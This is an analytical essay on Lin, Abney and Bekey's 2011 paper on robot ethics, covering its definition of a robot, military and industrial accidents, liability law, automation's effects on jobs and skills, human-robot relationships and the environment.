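# Lin, Abney and Bekey's 2011 paper "Robot ethics: Mapping the issues for a mechanized world"

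## The paper's origins and its definition of a robot

In 2011 the philosophers Patrick Lin and Keith Abney and the roboticist George Bekey published *Robot ethics: Mapping the issues for a mechanized world*, a survey of the moral, legal and social questions that robots raise. It appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (volume 175, pages 942–949), which had received the manuscript in September 2010 and put the article online in January 2011. By then robots were widely used outside factories. They vacuumed floors and entertained children, and by 2007 the US military had reportedly sent more than 5,000 of them to Iraq and Afghanistan, where they had neutralized some 10,000 roadside bombs.

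Lin, Abney and Bekey first define their terms and describe the jobs that robots were already doing, "from security to sex" in the words of the abstract. They then sort the issues into three groups (safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact) and call for addressing them early.

### From nanotechnology to military robots

Before he turned to robots, Lin worked on the ethics of nanotechnology. In 2003 he co-founded the Nanoethics Group, a network of scientists and ethicists who studied the consequences of engineering matter at very small scales, as the weekly New Times reported in *Small frontiers carry big possibilities*. He then joined California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo, where the group now called the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group started in 2007. According to Mustang News' *Cal Poly professors lay the groundwork for emerging technology and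 sciences*, the group worked on nanotechnology until the Iraq War raised interest in military robots. Lin then began working with Abney, a philosophy lecturer at Cal Poly, and Bekey, a retired professor of engineering from the University of Southern California.

In an interview in *Robots and Ethics*, Bekey (2010) recalled simulating the flight of an intercontinental missile as a young engineer. He worked on military systems in the 1960s, then largely left the area for some time. The US National Science Foundation funded most of his research, but in the 1990s he also took several large Defense Department contracts and grants for robotics work, and he grew "increasingly uncomfortable" with work on military robots. Some years later he saw a news item about Lin, who had just arrived at Cal Poly, and got in touch. The two wrote a proposal on robot ethics, and the US Office of Naval Research funded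 it.

The result was *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a long report to the Navy dated December 20, 2008, which the group released to the public the following February (Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, 2009). In it, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) said they wanted to guide research on such machines without hindering it. They thought it would be enough to aim for a robot that broke the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, rather than one that was ethically infallible. Most of the report concerns the battlefield, but its closing list of issues includes some from civilian life, and the 2011 article grew out of that wider interest.

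When Lin (2011) announced the article in *Robot Ethics* in February 2011, he explained that he and his co-authors had based it on the introductory chapter of a collection they were editing for MIT Press. The book was due that December.

### What earlier work had left out

Others had mapped the field before Lin, Abney and Bekey. In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded a project on the ethics of robotics, and participants met in Genoa in February and March 2006. The resulting *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) drew on more than 50 contributors from the sciences and humanities. The engineer Gianmarco Veruggio, who coordinated the project, wanted a systematic assessment of the ethical issues in robotics research and development, and hoped it would prompt further study across disciplines.

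Veruggio also limited the roadmap's scope to about ten years ahead and to the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, leaving out any ethics that a robot might have of its own. He judged it premature to discuss robot consciousness or free will, and so left out whether robots might deserve rights. He arranged the material by type of machine, such as humanoids, industrial robots, household servants and military robots, and gave the benefits, problems and recommendations for each. This arrangement suits an engineer who works on one kind of robot, but a division by issue is more helpful to someone who wants to follow a single problem, such as who is responsible for an accident, across settings as different as surgery and war.

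Lin, Abney and Bekey listed the roadmap among the references of the Navy report. In that report, they described a gap between computer and machine ethics on one side and military ethics on the other. They thought scholars were only beginning to ask about responsibility, risk and just use in war for machines that act with some independence. They also described civilian dilemmas outside those fields, including those raised by robots that look after the elderly or stand in for surgeons, and concluded that robot ethics was becoming a field of its own. They were more critical of the Pentagon, whose plan for unmanned systems from 2007 to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics". Bekey thought his team's work differed mostly in emphasis from other recent work on military robots, by the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey, because his team had paid more attention to the philosophy.

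Lin, Abney and Bekey use "robot ethics" to cover all the moral, legal and social questions that arise when people build, use and treat robots. Machine ethics is the narrower study of how to make a machine follow moral rules or make moral decisions. Programming an armed robot to hold its fire when a soldier surrenders is a problem in machine ethics, but whether an army should send that robot into a town at all is a question for robot ethics more broadly.

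In a March 2011 magazine editorial, *Roboethics*, Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos reserved "roboethics" for the broad human study and treated "robot ethics" as another name for machine ethics, nearly the reverse of the article's usage. They also described a third level, the morality of a hypothetical robot with a conscience and the freedom to choose, but set it aside as speculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* avoids this confusion by distinguishing systems as objects, which people make and use as tools, from systems as subjects, which might have an ethics of their own.

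### Sensing, thinking and acting

Lin, Abney and Bekey define a robot as an engineered machine that senses, thinks and acts. The definition comes from Bekey's earlier work in robotics, and the Navy report contains a much longer defence of it than would fit in the eight-page article.

Sensing means taking in information about the surroundings through sensors, without a person typing it in. Acting means exerting force on the world with actuators, such as motors that drive an arm or a wheel. A robot need not travel, so a factory arm bolted to the floor qualifies. An office computer does not qualify, even though it can print a page or open its disc drawer, because Lin and colleagues wanted a machine that could handle the physical world "to some meaningful degree".

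Most of the difficulty in this definition lies in the word "thinking". Lin and colleagues mean that the machine processes information from its sensors and from other sources, such as a set of programmed or learned rules, and makes some decisions autonomously. Their definition of a robot therefore depends on what autonomy means. They stipulate that it is the capacity to operate in the real world for extended periods without external control, once someone has switched the machine on, and at least in some areas of operation. Because autonomy in some areas is enough, the definition includes a machine that steers itself but waits for a human order before it does anything else.

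This notion of autonomy is deliberately much weaker than the one in moral philosophy, which involves free will and responsibility. Lin and colleagues had already noticed a problem with it in 2008. Every robot runs a program that somebody wrote, and if that counts as external control, no robot is autonomous. They simply stipulated that programmers and designers don't count in the chain of causes, so a robot can be autonomous even if its program fixes in advance what it will do in each situation. This is reasonable, since the practical question is whether anyone is steering the machine while it runs.

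### The test cases

The Predator, a US Air Force drone, is a robot under the paper's definition. People mostly fly it by remote control, but it makes some navigational decisions on its own, which is enough to meet the definition. A toy car that is controlled entirely by remote is not a robot, because the child makes every decision.

In the 2010 interview, Bekey drew a finer distinction about the same drone. He said the Predator is a robot in its takeoff, navigation, landing and stability, but not in its use as a weapon, so long as a human decides when to fire. Bekey's version seems better for ethical purposes. If a missile hits the wrong house, it is much more useful to know whether the machine or a person chose the target than to know that the aircraft as a whole was a robot.

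Lin, Abney and Bekey exclude toasters and landmines from their definition of a robot, though both are harder cases than they look. Read literally, their definition of autonomy fits a landmine very well, because a buried mine registers pressure, explodes when the pressure is high enough, and can stay armed for years with nobody in control of it. They had met this problem in a technical account by the defence researcher Patrick Hew, who measured autonomy by how long a system runs before it checks back with a human. On that measure a landmine has infinite autonomy. They replied that the measure is irrelevant to ethics, where the trouble comes from machines that make unforeseen choices, and that it is incoherent to ascribe autonomy to things that do not think.

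The reply is sensible about landmines, but it leaves the definitions circular. A robot must think, thinking means deciding autonomously, and only thinking things can be autonomous. The definitions need an independent account of thinking, and the authors gave conflicting ones. The 2008 report requires thought "in a deliberative, non-mechanical sense", or at least the appearance of it. Two years later, Bekey called the word "purposely vague" and extended it to simple yes-or-no decisions. A pressure switch makes a yes-or-no decision, so it is hard to see why a landmine wouldn't count as a robot on his reading.

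Roxxxy, a talking doll that its maker launched in 2010 as the world's first sex robot, is a less clear-cut example of the same weakness. Lin and colleagues doubted that it was a robot at all, since it seemed to respond to its sensors without thinking for itself. They may well be right, but the article doesn't distinguish responding to a sensor from deciding by a programmed rule, and elsewhere in the definition programmed rules are enough for thinking. Thinking is probably best read as a matter of degree, with mines and toasters near the bottom and the Predator's navigation some way up. Lin and colleagues came close to this reading when they described autonomy as a spectrum in a footnote to the Navy report. Reading thinking this way leaves "robot" without a sharp lower boundary, but that matters little in a survey of ethical issues, because the machines near the boundary raise few of the questions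 that the article goes on to discuss.

### Software robots and the case for a separate field

The paper's definition is in some ways broader than most people would expect, since it allows for biological robots and for virtual ones made only of software. Yet the paper argues for a separate field of robot ethics on the grounds that machines that act physically pose special risks, such as running into someone. That argument doesn't cover virtual robots.

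Lin, Abney and Bekey never quite agreed on whether a robot could be virtual. In 2008 they left the possibility open, but also wrote that a robot's output must, for practical purposes, go beyond "manipulation of data or pixels". They adjusted their account of autonomy to include self-directed avatars, characters that run by themselves in a virtual world, yet kept the phrase "real-world environment" in the final wording. Bekey, however, took the same three verbs, "senses, thinks and acts", to imply a physical system situated in the real world and to rule out both living organisms and programs that merely sit on a computer.

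*Robots and AI are not one moral category* (Küçükuncular, 2026) does not discuss the 2011 article, but it gives reasons to side with Bekey on the question where that article is inconsistent. Küçükuncular treats robotics as the engineering of bodies that sense and act in the physical world, and AI as a family of computing techniques that may or may not run inside such a body. The two tend to do harm in different ways. A recommender system that fails usually misinforms people or distributes things unfairly. A robot that fails can injure someone immediately, and even one that works as intended can block a doorway or touch a patient who finds it hard to refuse.

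Different harms require different evidence. For software, evaluators often look at whether the data are representative, whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, and whether people can contest a decision. A robot needs the same checks where they apply, plus hazard analysis, safe stopping, and proof that a human can override it in practice. Küçükuncular concludes that a robot may meet the usual expectations of AI ethics and still be unacceptable because of what happens when it interacts with people. Software can also pass every safety test and still treat people unjustly.

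Küçükuncular grants that the separation has limits. A care robot that decides whom to attend to first can be biased in the same way as a hospital's triage software. Some of the questions in the 2011 article also do not depend on a body. For example, the question of who is responsible when a machine makes a choice that nobody foresaw applies to programs as well as drones.

A present-day software agent is hard to classify under this definition. Suppose someone asks a language model to repair a faulty program, and it spends several hours reading files, running tests and rewriting code. It takes in its test results without anyone typing them in, which is a fair equivalent of sensing. It makes many more decisions than the Predator's navigation did, and nobody steers it while it works. Only its ability to act is in doubt, because nothing moves. The agent is therefore not a robot on Bekey's reading,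 but it very likely is on the article's, because a virtual robot could hardly act except by changing data.

Bekey's answer is better for robot ethics because it ties the definition of a robot to the reason for having the field. But it leaves the agent's own moral problems to a neighbouring subject, where people will have to repeat many of the same arguments about responsibility. The boundary is also easy to cross, because if the same agent is connected to a mechanical arm in a warehouse, the two together are a robot by anyone's definition.

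## Safety, errors and legal responsibility

Lin, Abney and Bekey treat safety and law as parts of one problem. Teams of programmers write the millions of lines of code in a complex machine, and some of those lines will contain mistakes. A mistake in an office program usually loses someone an unsaved document, but the same kind of mistake in a robot, which has weight and motors, can kill, and someone must then be held responsible. They cite three accidents to link code to injury. Inquiries or courts examined all three, but only one clearly involved a software error.

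### Three accidents

On August 2, 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after takeoff, the ground crew lost contact with it. The helicopter was programmed to return to base in that situation, but it veered northwest, FlightGlobal (2010) reported. It flew 23 miles, into the restricted airspace around Washington, before operators switched to another control station and recovered it. It was still about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

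The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and wrote a fix. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), an operator's command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-contact routine, and the helicopter abandoned the routine and flew on. This is good evidence for the claim about software. The fault appeared only when two ordinary events coincided, and the fleet had by then flown more than 1,000 hours, which suggests that such a fault can stay hidden through a lot of testing.

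The South African case is much weaker. Lin, Abney and Bekey describe a semi-autonomous robotic cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Soon after the accident, ITWeb reported that the army was looking into a possible software glitch. But the defence minister, Lekota, told parliament that the crews had their guns on manual that day (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within preset limits. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrels in position. One gun jammed and technicians repaired it. When it fired again, it swung completely to the left, towards the other crews, and let off 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Lekota counted 15 injured, one more than Lin, Abney and Bekey.

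In January 2008 a board of inquiry found that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. According to Semono's *Lekota* (2008), ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about an earlier pin failure in another country. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reported that the board and the police both ruled out a software glitch. They also ruled out negligence, but Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, disagreed. He had information suggesting that the gun lacked its end-stops, which keep it from turning outside a permitted arc.

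The public evidence is mostly the minister's summary. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, an opposition politician calls on a later minister to publish the completed report. Even so, the main finding had been public for more than two and a half years when Lin, Abney and Bekey submitted their article, and it does not support a claim about code. The crew had aimed the gun by hand and clamped it, so it was making no decisions when it killed and hardly counted as a robot under the article's own definition.

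The 1979 death happened at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker, had gone into an automated storage area to investigate a malfunction when a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987). His family sued Litton, which had designed and built the system, for negligent design and failure to warn. They claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A jury found Litton liable and awarded $10 million, and Litton then settled for less without admitting negligence. When the case reached the state supreme court, Justice Levin wrote in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989) of a "malfunctioning robotic machine" but did not trace the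 malfunction to software.

The helicopter is therefore the only real support for the claim about software, and it injured nobody. The two fatal accidents had more ordinary causes. A pin broke in the one that killed nine soldiers, and in the other a one-ton vehicle moved through a space where a man was working. The difference matters for prevention, because the soldiers might have been saved by an end-stop but not by better code.

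### Limiting what a robot can do

Lin, Abney and Bekey consider protections that don't depend on programming. Designers could give robots weak motors or soft limbs. Armies could arm them only with non-lethal weapons, or use them only in a "kill box", an area where commanders presume that every human is an enemy. Each protection makes the robot less useful. A soft, weak machine could not have moved castings around the Flat Rock plant, and a robot that can fight only in a kill box is no use in a town where civilians live. A kill box also protects civilians only if the commanders' presumption is true, which the robot cannot check.

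Factories often avoid choosing between strength and safety by keeping people and machines apart. Litton's system had a lockout meant to shut the machine down before anyone went in, and Litton alleged that Ford let Williams enter with the lockout off. Because a lockout stops work whenever someone needs to go inside, a busy plant has a reason to skip it.

A kill-switch is meant to let the owner of a runaway robot stop it from a distance, but an attacker can try to use the same channel. In their 2008 report to the Navy, Lin and colleagues had already worried that enemies might capture or hack military robots and turn them on their owners. Encryption helps against false commands, but an enemy can also jam the signal, so designers have to decide in advance what the robot will do if it loses contact. Stopping makes it easy to capture, and carrying on means nobody can call it back. The Fire Scout's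 designers chose a return to base, a sensible compromise, but the software failed to carry it out. The Register also describes a Reaper drone over Afghanistan that did not follow its safety routines and headed for the border. Its operators never regained control, and a US fighter had to shoot it down.

### How safe is safe enough

Lin, Abney and Bekey also ask how safe a robot should be before it goes on sale, and whether the precautionary principle should apply. Under that principle, a technology that could cause serious harm should not be released until someone has shown that it is safe enough. There was little data on this in 2011, but driverless taxis now provide a great deal.

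*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported in November that Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, found its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. By Waymo's own count, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. The human figure is adjusted upward to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be roughly 2.6 and the reduction about 74%.

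Researchers outside the company reached a similar result with older data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer of all crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The rate for this broader group varied widely by city. It was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company discloses its mileage. The study, *Rise of the machines*, therefore limits its results to the vehicles it examined.

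Waymo's 82% figure covers only surface streets, and Waymo does not yet have enough miles for a reliable estimate of deaths alone. The figure also compares the cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

In November 2026 California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, as Sataua reported. Waymo said that nobody had crashed or been hurt, but it paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. The ban is compatible with the crash figures, which did not cover freeways. An average over past miles is weak evidence about situations those miles did not include. A software fault also differs from a human lapse because every car with the same program has it, so a fleet can misread road closures in the same way wherever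 they occur.

A strict precautionary principle would be hard to apply here, because it would require evidence that only driving on public roads can provide. A RAND Corporation study cited by Waymo found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The best approach is probably to release the cars in stages, with separate permission for each kind of road. This would require better public data than the United States now collects. Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough before release, using a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. It does not offer its crash record as proof. Outsiders need to be able to check the safety case, because the company is arguing for the safety of its own product.

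### Who answers for the harm

Lin, Abney and Bekey list many people who might be accountable when a military robot harms someone it should not have: the programmer, the manufacturer, the team that reviewed the weapon's legality, the officer who bought it, the field commander, the robot's handler and even the US president, as commander in chief. All of them contribute to what the robot does, but the list does not establish which of them is responsible.

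One way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have foreseen the failure and who could have prevented it. Suppose the Fire Scout had crashed into a house. The handler had sent an ordinary command at an unlucky moment and could hardly have known that it would cancel the return to base. The manufacturer's programmers and testers had a much better chance of finding the fault. A commander who knew about the fault and ordered the flight anyway would be more to blame than any of them. The president seems responsible only for the decision to use such machines at all.

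The party that pays for an injury can also differ from the party to blame. After settling with Williams's family, Litton tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had neither sent Williams to Litton's training nor kept him out while the lockout was off. Litton lost. Levin explained that Michigan law generally protected employers from such claims because injured workers were compensated in another way, and that Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses. The courts never had to decide how careless Ford had been.

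The case also qualifies the article's statement that product liability law was largely untested in robotics. Ordinary negligence and warranty rules had been applied in the 1980s to a death caused by a robot, though not yet to a robot that learns or one whose choices surprise its builders.

Lin, Abney and Bekey thought liability law was moving towards releasing manufacturers, and gave the example of software licence agreements, in which users often sign away claims. European law has since moved the other way. Directive 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985, and EU countries must apply it to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. Courts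 may order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can also be liable for a later software update, or for failing to supply one that safety required. A licence agreement cannot remove the injured person's rights under the directive.

This addresses much of the article's worry about civilian robots, but it leaves a gap for machines that behave in ways their makers did not foresee. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may restrict that defence. The directive also deals with compensation from businesses, so it does little to divide responsibility between a field commander and a president.

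### Holding the robot itself responsible

Lin, Abney and Bekey also suggest that as robots become more autonomous, it may be plausible to hold the robot itself responsible if it has enough of the features of a person. To make this seem less far-fetched, they point to research that joins computers to biological brains. A conscious human being has rights, and she would presumably keep them if surgeons replaced part of her brain with an artificial part that did the same work. If the surgeons continued until more than half of her brain or body was artificial, she would be more robot than human and would still have rights, which makes the idea of robot rights more plausible.

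The argument counts against the view that artificial material rules out rights. But it starts with someone who already has rights, and shows only that she could keep them. It does not show that a newly built robot, which has no earlier rights to keep, would have any.

Extending the patient's rights to a robot requires a further premise, that rights depend on what a being is like now and not on its history. If that is true, a machine built from scratch to match the patient after her last operation would have the same rights she has. The premise is attractive because it would be odd to deny rights to a being that thinks and suffers exactly as she does merely because it never had a childhood. But it supports rights only for machines whose minds closely resemble a human's, and the robots in the article are far from that.

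The condition that the new parts must preserve the brain's important functions is also a problem. If the patient need only talk and reason as before, her conscious experience might have faded without anyone noticing. If she must remain conscious, the argument assumes that artificial parts can support consciousness, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute.

Even if the argument worked, it would establish that robots have rights, not that they can be held responsible. A baby has rights but isn't held responsible for anything. A company is a more useful model for anyone who wants to make robots liable, because it can be liable in court although it has no feelings. The European Parliament had something like this in mind in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". The 2024 directive instead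 makes manufacturers and other businesses liable, which is the better choice for present machines. A robot owns nothing, so a judgement against it would help a victim only if someone had put up money on its behalf, and the law can hold that person liable directly.

### Programming a robot to obey

Another way to reduce harm is to program robots to follow the law or a code of ethics. Lin, Abney and Bekey think this is much harder than it sounds, because laws are often vague and depend on context. To follow the rule against attacking civilians, for example, a robot must tell a civilian from a fighter out of uniform. The laws of war also forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and no sensor measures either quantity. Lin and colleagues had warned in 2008 that getting a robot to comply with the laws of war and its rules of engagement might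 be harder than it first appears.

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics have the same problem. The first forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov later added a law that puts humanity as a whole above any individual. His plots depend on loopholes in these laws. An armed robot could not follow the first law at all. A surgical robot has to cut people to help them, and a robot that took the clause about inaction literally would have to stop its owner from smoking.

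A robot's obedience to the law can also conflict with its obedience to people. Lin and colleagues listed the refusal of an otherwise legitimate order among the risks of military robots. A robot that never refuses orders will carry out unlawful ones, but one that can refuse will sometimes do so wrongly, and this may happen during a battle. Designers have to decide which of these errors they would rather risk, because no program will judge every case correctly.

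### Privacy, borders and the landmine ban

Smaller and more common cameras were already creating a privacy problem when Lin, Abney and Bekey wrote, and robots make it worse. Unlike a fixed security camera, a robot can carry a camera into a bedroom or follow someone down a street, and its owner may have bought it for another purpose. The Pentagon's 2007 plan for unmanned systems mentioned privacy in one sentence, which acknowledged that some people had raised the issue.

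A robot's recordings are often valuable for the same reason they are intrusive. In 2008 Lin and colleagues hoped that robots would act as "unblinking observers" and discourage war crimes by reporting them, but feared that soldiers would trust each other less if a robot recorded everything they did. Driverless cars raise the same conflict, because the sensors that document a crash also record uninvolved people. Rules limiting how long a company may keep recordings and who may see them would therefore do more good than a ban on recording.

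Rules on robots, including those on liability and weapons, will differ between countries. Lin, Abney and Bekey ask whose law and ethics should set the standard, and what happens if there is none. A country with lax rules might attract developers, and robots built there could then cause harm elsewhere. They note that countries already differ on military law, since the United States has not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

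Lin, Abney and Bekey also use that treaty as an example of regulation that came too late. Armies had used landmines for centuries before an international agreement restricting them took effect in 1983. The Ottawa Convention, which banned them fully, took effect only in 1999, after mines had killed and maimed large numbers of civilians. Lin, Abney and Bekey fear that people may likewise recognize only in retrospect that some uses of military robots were plainly wrong. They do not count a landmine as a robot, but the comparison works because both can kill without anyone deciding to at that moment.

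The landmine ban has since become a less reassuring example of what a ban can do. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia, although the text does not provide for suspension. More than 160 countries remain members, but the governments that left had known for decades what mines do to civilians and left because they had come to fear an invasion more. An early ban on some kind of armed robot would face the same pressure, and probably more, because governments would not yet have seen what the weapon does to civilians.

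## Social impact and the limits of the three-part division

Robots can change a society without malfunctioning or breaking any law. Lin, Abney and Bekey put four such changes in their third group, social impact. People may lose their jobs, lose skills as they come to depend on machines, and relate to each other differently, and robots may damage the environment. The evidence for these concerns was uneven in 2011 and remains uneven in places.

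### Jobs

The standard economic reply to fears about automation is that displaced workers move to work in which they have a comparative advantage, which they can have even if robots are better at everything. Suppose a factory's robots weld ten times as fast as its workers and inspect parts twice as fast. If it doesn't have enough robots for both tasks, it does best when the robots weld and the people inspect. Making robots also creates jobs. On this view, protecting the old jobs only preserves inefficiency.

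Lin, Abney and Bekey answered that theory and efficiency are little comfort to someone who needs a job to feed a family. They added that side effects can cancel the savings, as when a company moves its call centre abroad and its customers get worse service. They identified a gap in the economic argument but didn't refute it. A displaced welder may well be useful somewhere else, but the new job may be in another town, pay less, or come too late.

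The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo measured the effect of robots on employment and wages in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007 that had different shares of workers in industries adopting robots quickly. A local slump might affect how many robots firms buy, so they predicted each area's exposure from the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42%, after allowing for the benefit of cheaper goods to other areas. So the displaced workers did not all move on to something better, at least in those years. But the estimate covers industrial robots and may not apply to robots in homes and hospitals.

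Japan is a more favourable case for the economic reply. Its working-age population is likely to shrink by nearly 15 million over the next two decades, and the government wants robots to fill unwanted jobs in warehouses, factories and data centres (Fortune, 2026). This plan has no measured results yet. Lin, Abney and Bekey also thought robots could displace people whether a workforce was growing or shrinking, and a national labour shortage does little to help a warehouse worker who can't do the remaining jobs.

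Lin, Abney and Bekey's figure for Japan, that about one worker in 25 was a robot, is far too high for the workforce as a whole. Japan had 355,562 industrial robots in operation at the end of 2008, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body (*World Robotics 2009*, 2009). It had 63.85 million employed people that year, or about 180 for each robot, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan (*Labour Force Survey Results in 2008*, 2009). For one worker in 25 to be a robot, Japan would have needed about 2.6 million robots, at least twice as many as the IFR counted worldwide.

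The figure is more accurate for factories. Guizzo (2008) reported in *The Rise of the Machines* that Japan had 295 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, or one for every 34. By 2024 it had 446, or one for every 22, according to the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026). The article's figure was therefore too high even for manufacturing when the article appeared, but it is roughly right for manufacturing now.

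### Dependence and lost skills

Lin, Abney and Bekey took dependence on machines more seriously in 2011 than they had in their 2008 report to the Navy. In that report, they wrote that dependence did not seem to have "much force" as a general objection to technology. People may calculate less well since the calculator was invented, they argued, but would rather keep it. Lin and colleagues could imagine an attack that cut the power and left a hospital with neither working robots nor trained surgeons, but they saw no reason to expect people to lose a skill like heart surgery to that degree.

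Lin, Abney and Bekey warned that if robots become better at difficult operations, fewer people will perform them and the skill may gradually disappear. They also thought that dependence on technology makes a society fragile, and recalled the panic before the year 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the new date.

The later view is more convincing, at least for surgery. Arithmetic is easy to practise and schools still teach it, but surgeons learn largely by operating on patients. Once a robot does an operation better, it is hard to justify letting a trainee do it. In *Ethics of Social Robotics*, the roboticist Carme Torras (2024) reports a proposal that would be a partial remedy for systems in which a person and a machine share control. The machine would hand back control at scheduled moments so that the person stays attentive and keeps the skill. In an operating theatre,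 this would mean a slightly worse operation for some patients, and a hospital would have to decide how much it values having surgeons who can still operate themselves.

In an interview with Beal (2016), *Ethicist cites five considerations for a transforming society*, Lin also worried about a loss of interest. He said a family might trust a grandmother's robot so much that they check on her less often. They would still know how to look after her, but would have lost the habit.

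### Relationships

By 2011, robots were already helping to look after children and older people, and the press had reported that some soldiers wept over the loss of bomb-disposal robots that had saved their lives. These reports show that people can grow attached to a machine that looks nothing like a person, but not how often this happens or whether it hurts them. Lin, Abney and Bekey acknowledged that there was little research on such relationships and that nobody knew whether replacing human company with robots would cause psychological harm.

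Somewhat better evidence was available from the psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues, who had studied how people related to AIBO, a robot dog. In one study of online discussions, 60% of the forum members described AIBO as having mental states, but only 12% of the postings gave it moral standing, for example by saying that it had rights or deserved respect. In another study, 76% of children gave AIBO moral standing, compared with 86% for a live dog. The two results are hard to compare, partly because the second study counted children as giving AIBO moral standing if they said it was wrong to throw it away, which they might also say about an expensive computer.

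Research has grown since then, but it is still narrow. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 papers on social robots in health care, education and homes, 25 of which included an empirical study. Their tables list 17 papers that discuss robots replacing human contact, eight on robots bringing people together, and five on robots as company. These counts don't measure how often robots actually replace human contact. All the papers came from North America and Western Europe, a serious gap because Japan is among the countries most interested in robot care.

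It is easier to explain how a bond with a robot might do harm than to say how often it does. Torras describes the fear that an easy attachment to a robot will weaken a person's motivation for human relationships, which take more effort. She also describes the risk that friends and relatives will stay away because the robot has taken over the care. But she points out that human carers sometimes feign affection to make patients feel better, so it may be acceptable for robots to do so too. The comparison is only partly fair, because a nurse who sometimes feigns warmth may feel it at other times.

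### The environment

Robots add to electronic waste, which often contains heavy metals, and they need energy and rare-earth elements. Lin, Abney and Bekey also worried that networked robots would increase the radio waves around us. They noted that some people had blamed mobile phones, perhaps unfairly, for illness and the decline of honeybees. They were right to be cautious, because the evidence was thin. The worry also has little to do with robots in particular, since any wireless device raises it.

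The concern about waste is better founded, but the article doesn't estimate how much waste robots create. The IFR argued in 2009 that automation is the key to "more eco-friendly production", partly because industrial robots waste less material, but it gave no estimate either. Whether a robot adds to waste or reduces it probably depends on the type of robot. An industrial robot lasts 12 to 15 years, according to the IFR, and may save a good deal of material in that time. The IFR also expected people to buy about 6.8 million toy and leisure robots between 2009 and 2012, most of them very cheap, and many of those probably became rubbish much sooner.

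### One care robot in all three groups

Suppose a robot looks after an 85-year-old widower who lives alone. It helps him out of his chair, reminds him to take his pills and talks with him. One evening he falls while the robot is helping him up.

Suppose a care robot drops a man while lifting him. The fall looks like a matter of safety and errors, and an engineer will want to know whether the robot misjudged his weight. His daughter will want to know who is responsible, which Lin, Abney and Bekey put under law and ethics. If he had told the robot to let go, it also matters whether the robot should have obeyed. And if he lay on the floor until morning because his neighbours had stopped visiting once he had the robot, the harm was partly a social impact.

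The robot's camera recorded the fall. Privacy comes under law and ethics, but if a hacker can watch the recording, the robot also has a security fault. The feeling of being watched may change how the man behaves at home, even if nobody ever looks. Turning the camera off in the evening would protect his privacy, but it would also remove evidence of who was responsible for the fall.

The robot replaced an aide who used to visit him twice a day. Her lost job is a social impact, but losing her also made him less safe, because she might have noticed that he had been unsteady all week.

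Meanwhile he has grown fond of the robot and confides in it. Torras notes that people who bond with a robot may disclose more about themselves, so his affection makes the privacy problem worse. Under law and ethics, Lin, Abney and Bekey ask whether people may hand the care of the old and the young to machines that seem a poor substitute for human company, though perhaps better than no company or abusive company. Under social impact, they ask what robot companionship will do to people. The first question is hard to answer without knowing much about the second.

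Lin, Abney and Bekey describe the three groups as broad and interrelated, so this overlap is not a mistake. The groups sort questions, and one event can raise questions in several groups. The division works well as a checklist for a new machine but is less useful for finding conflicts between the groups, such as the one over the camera.

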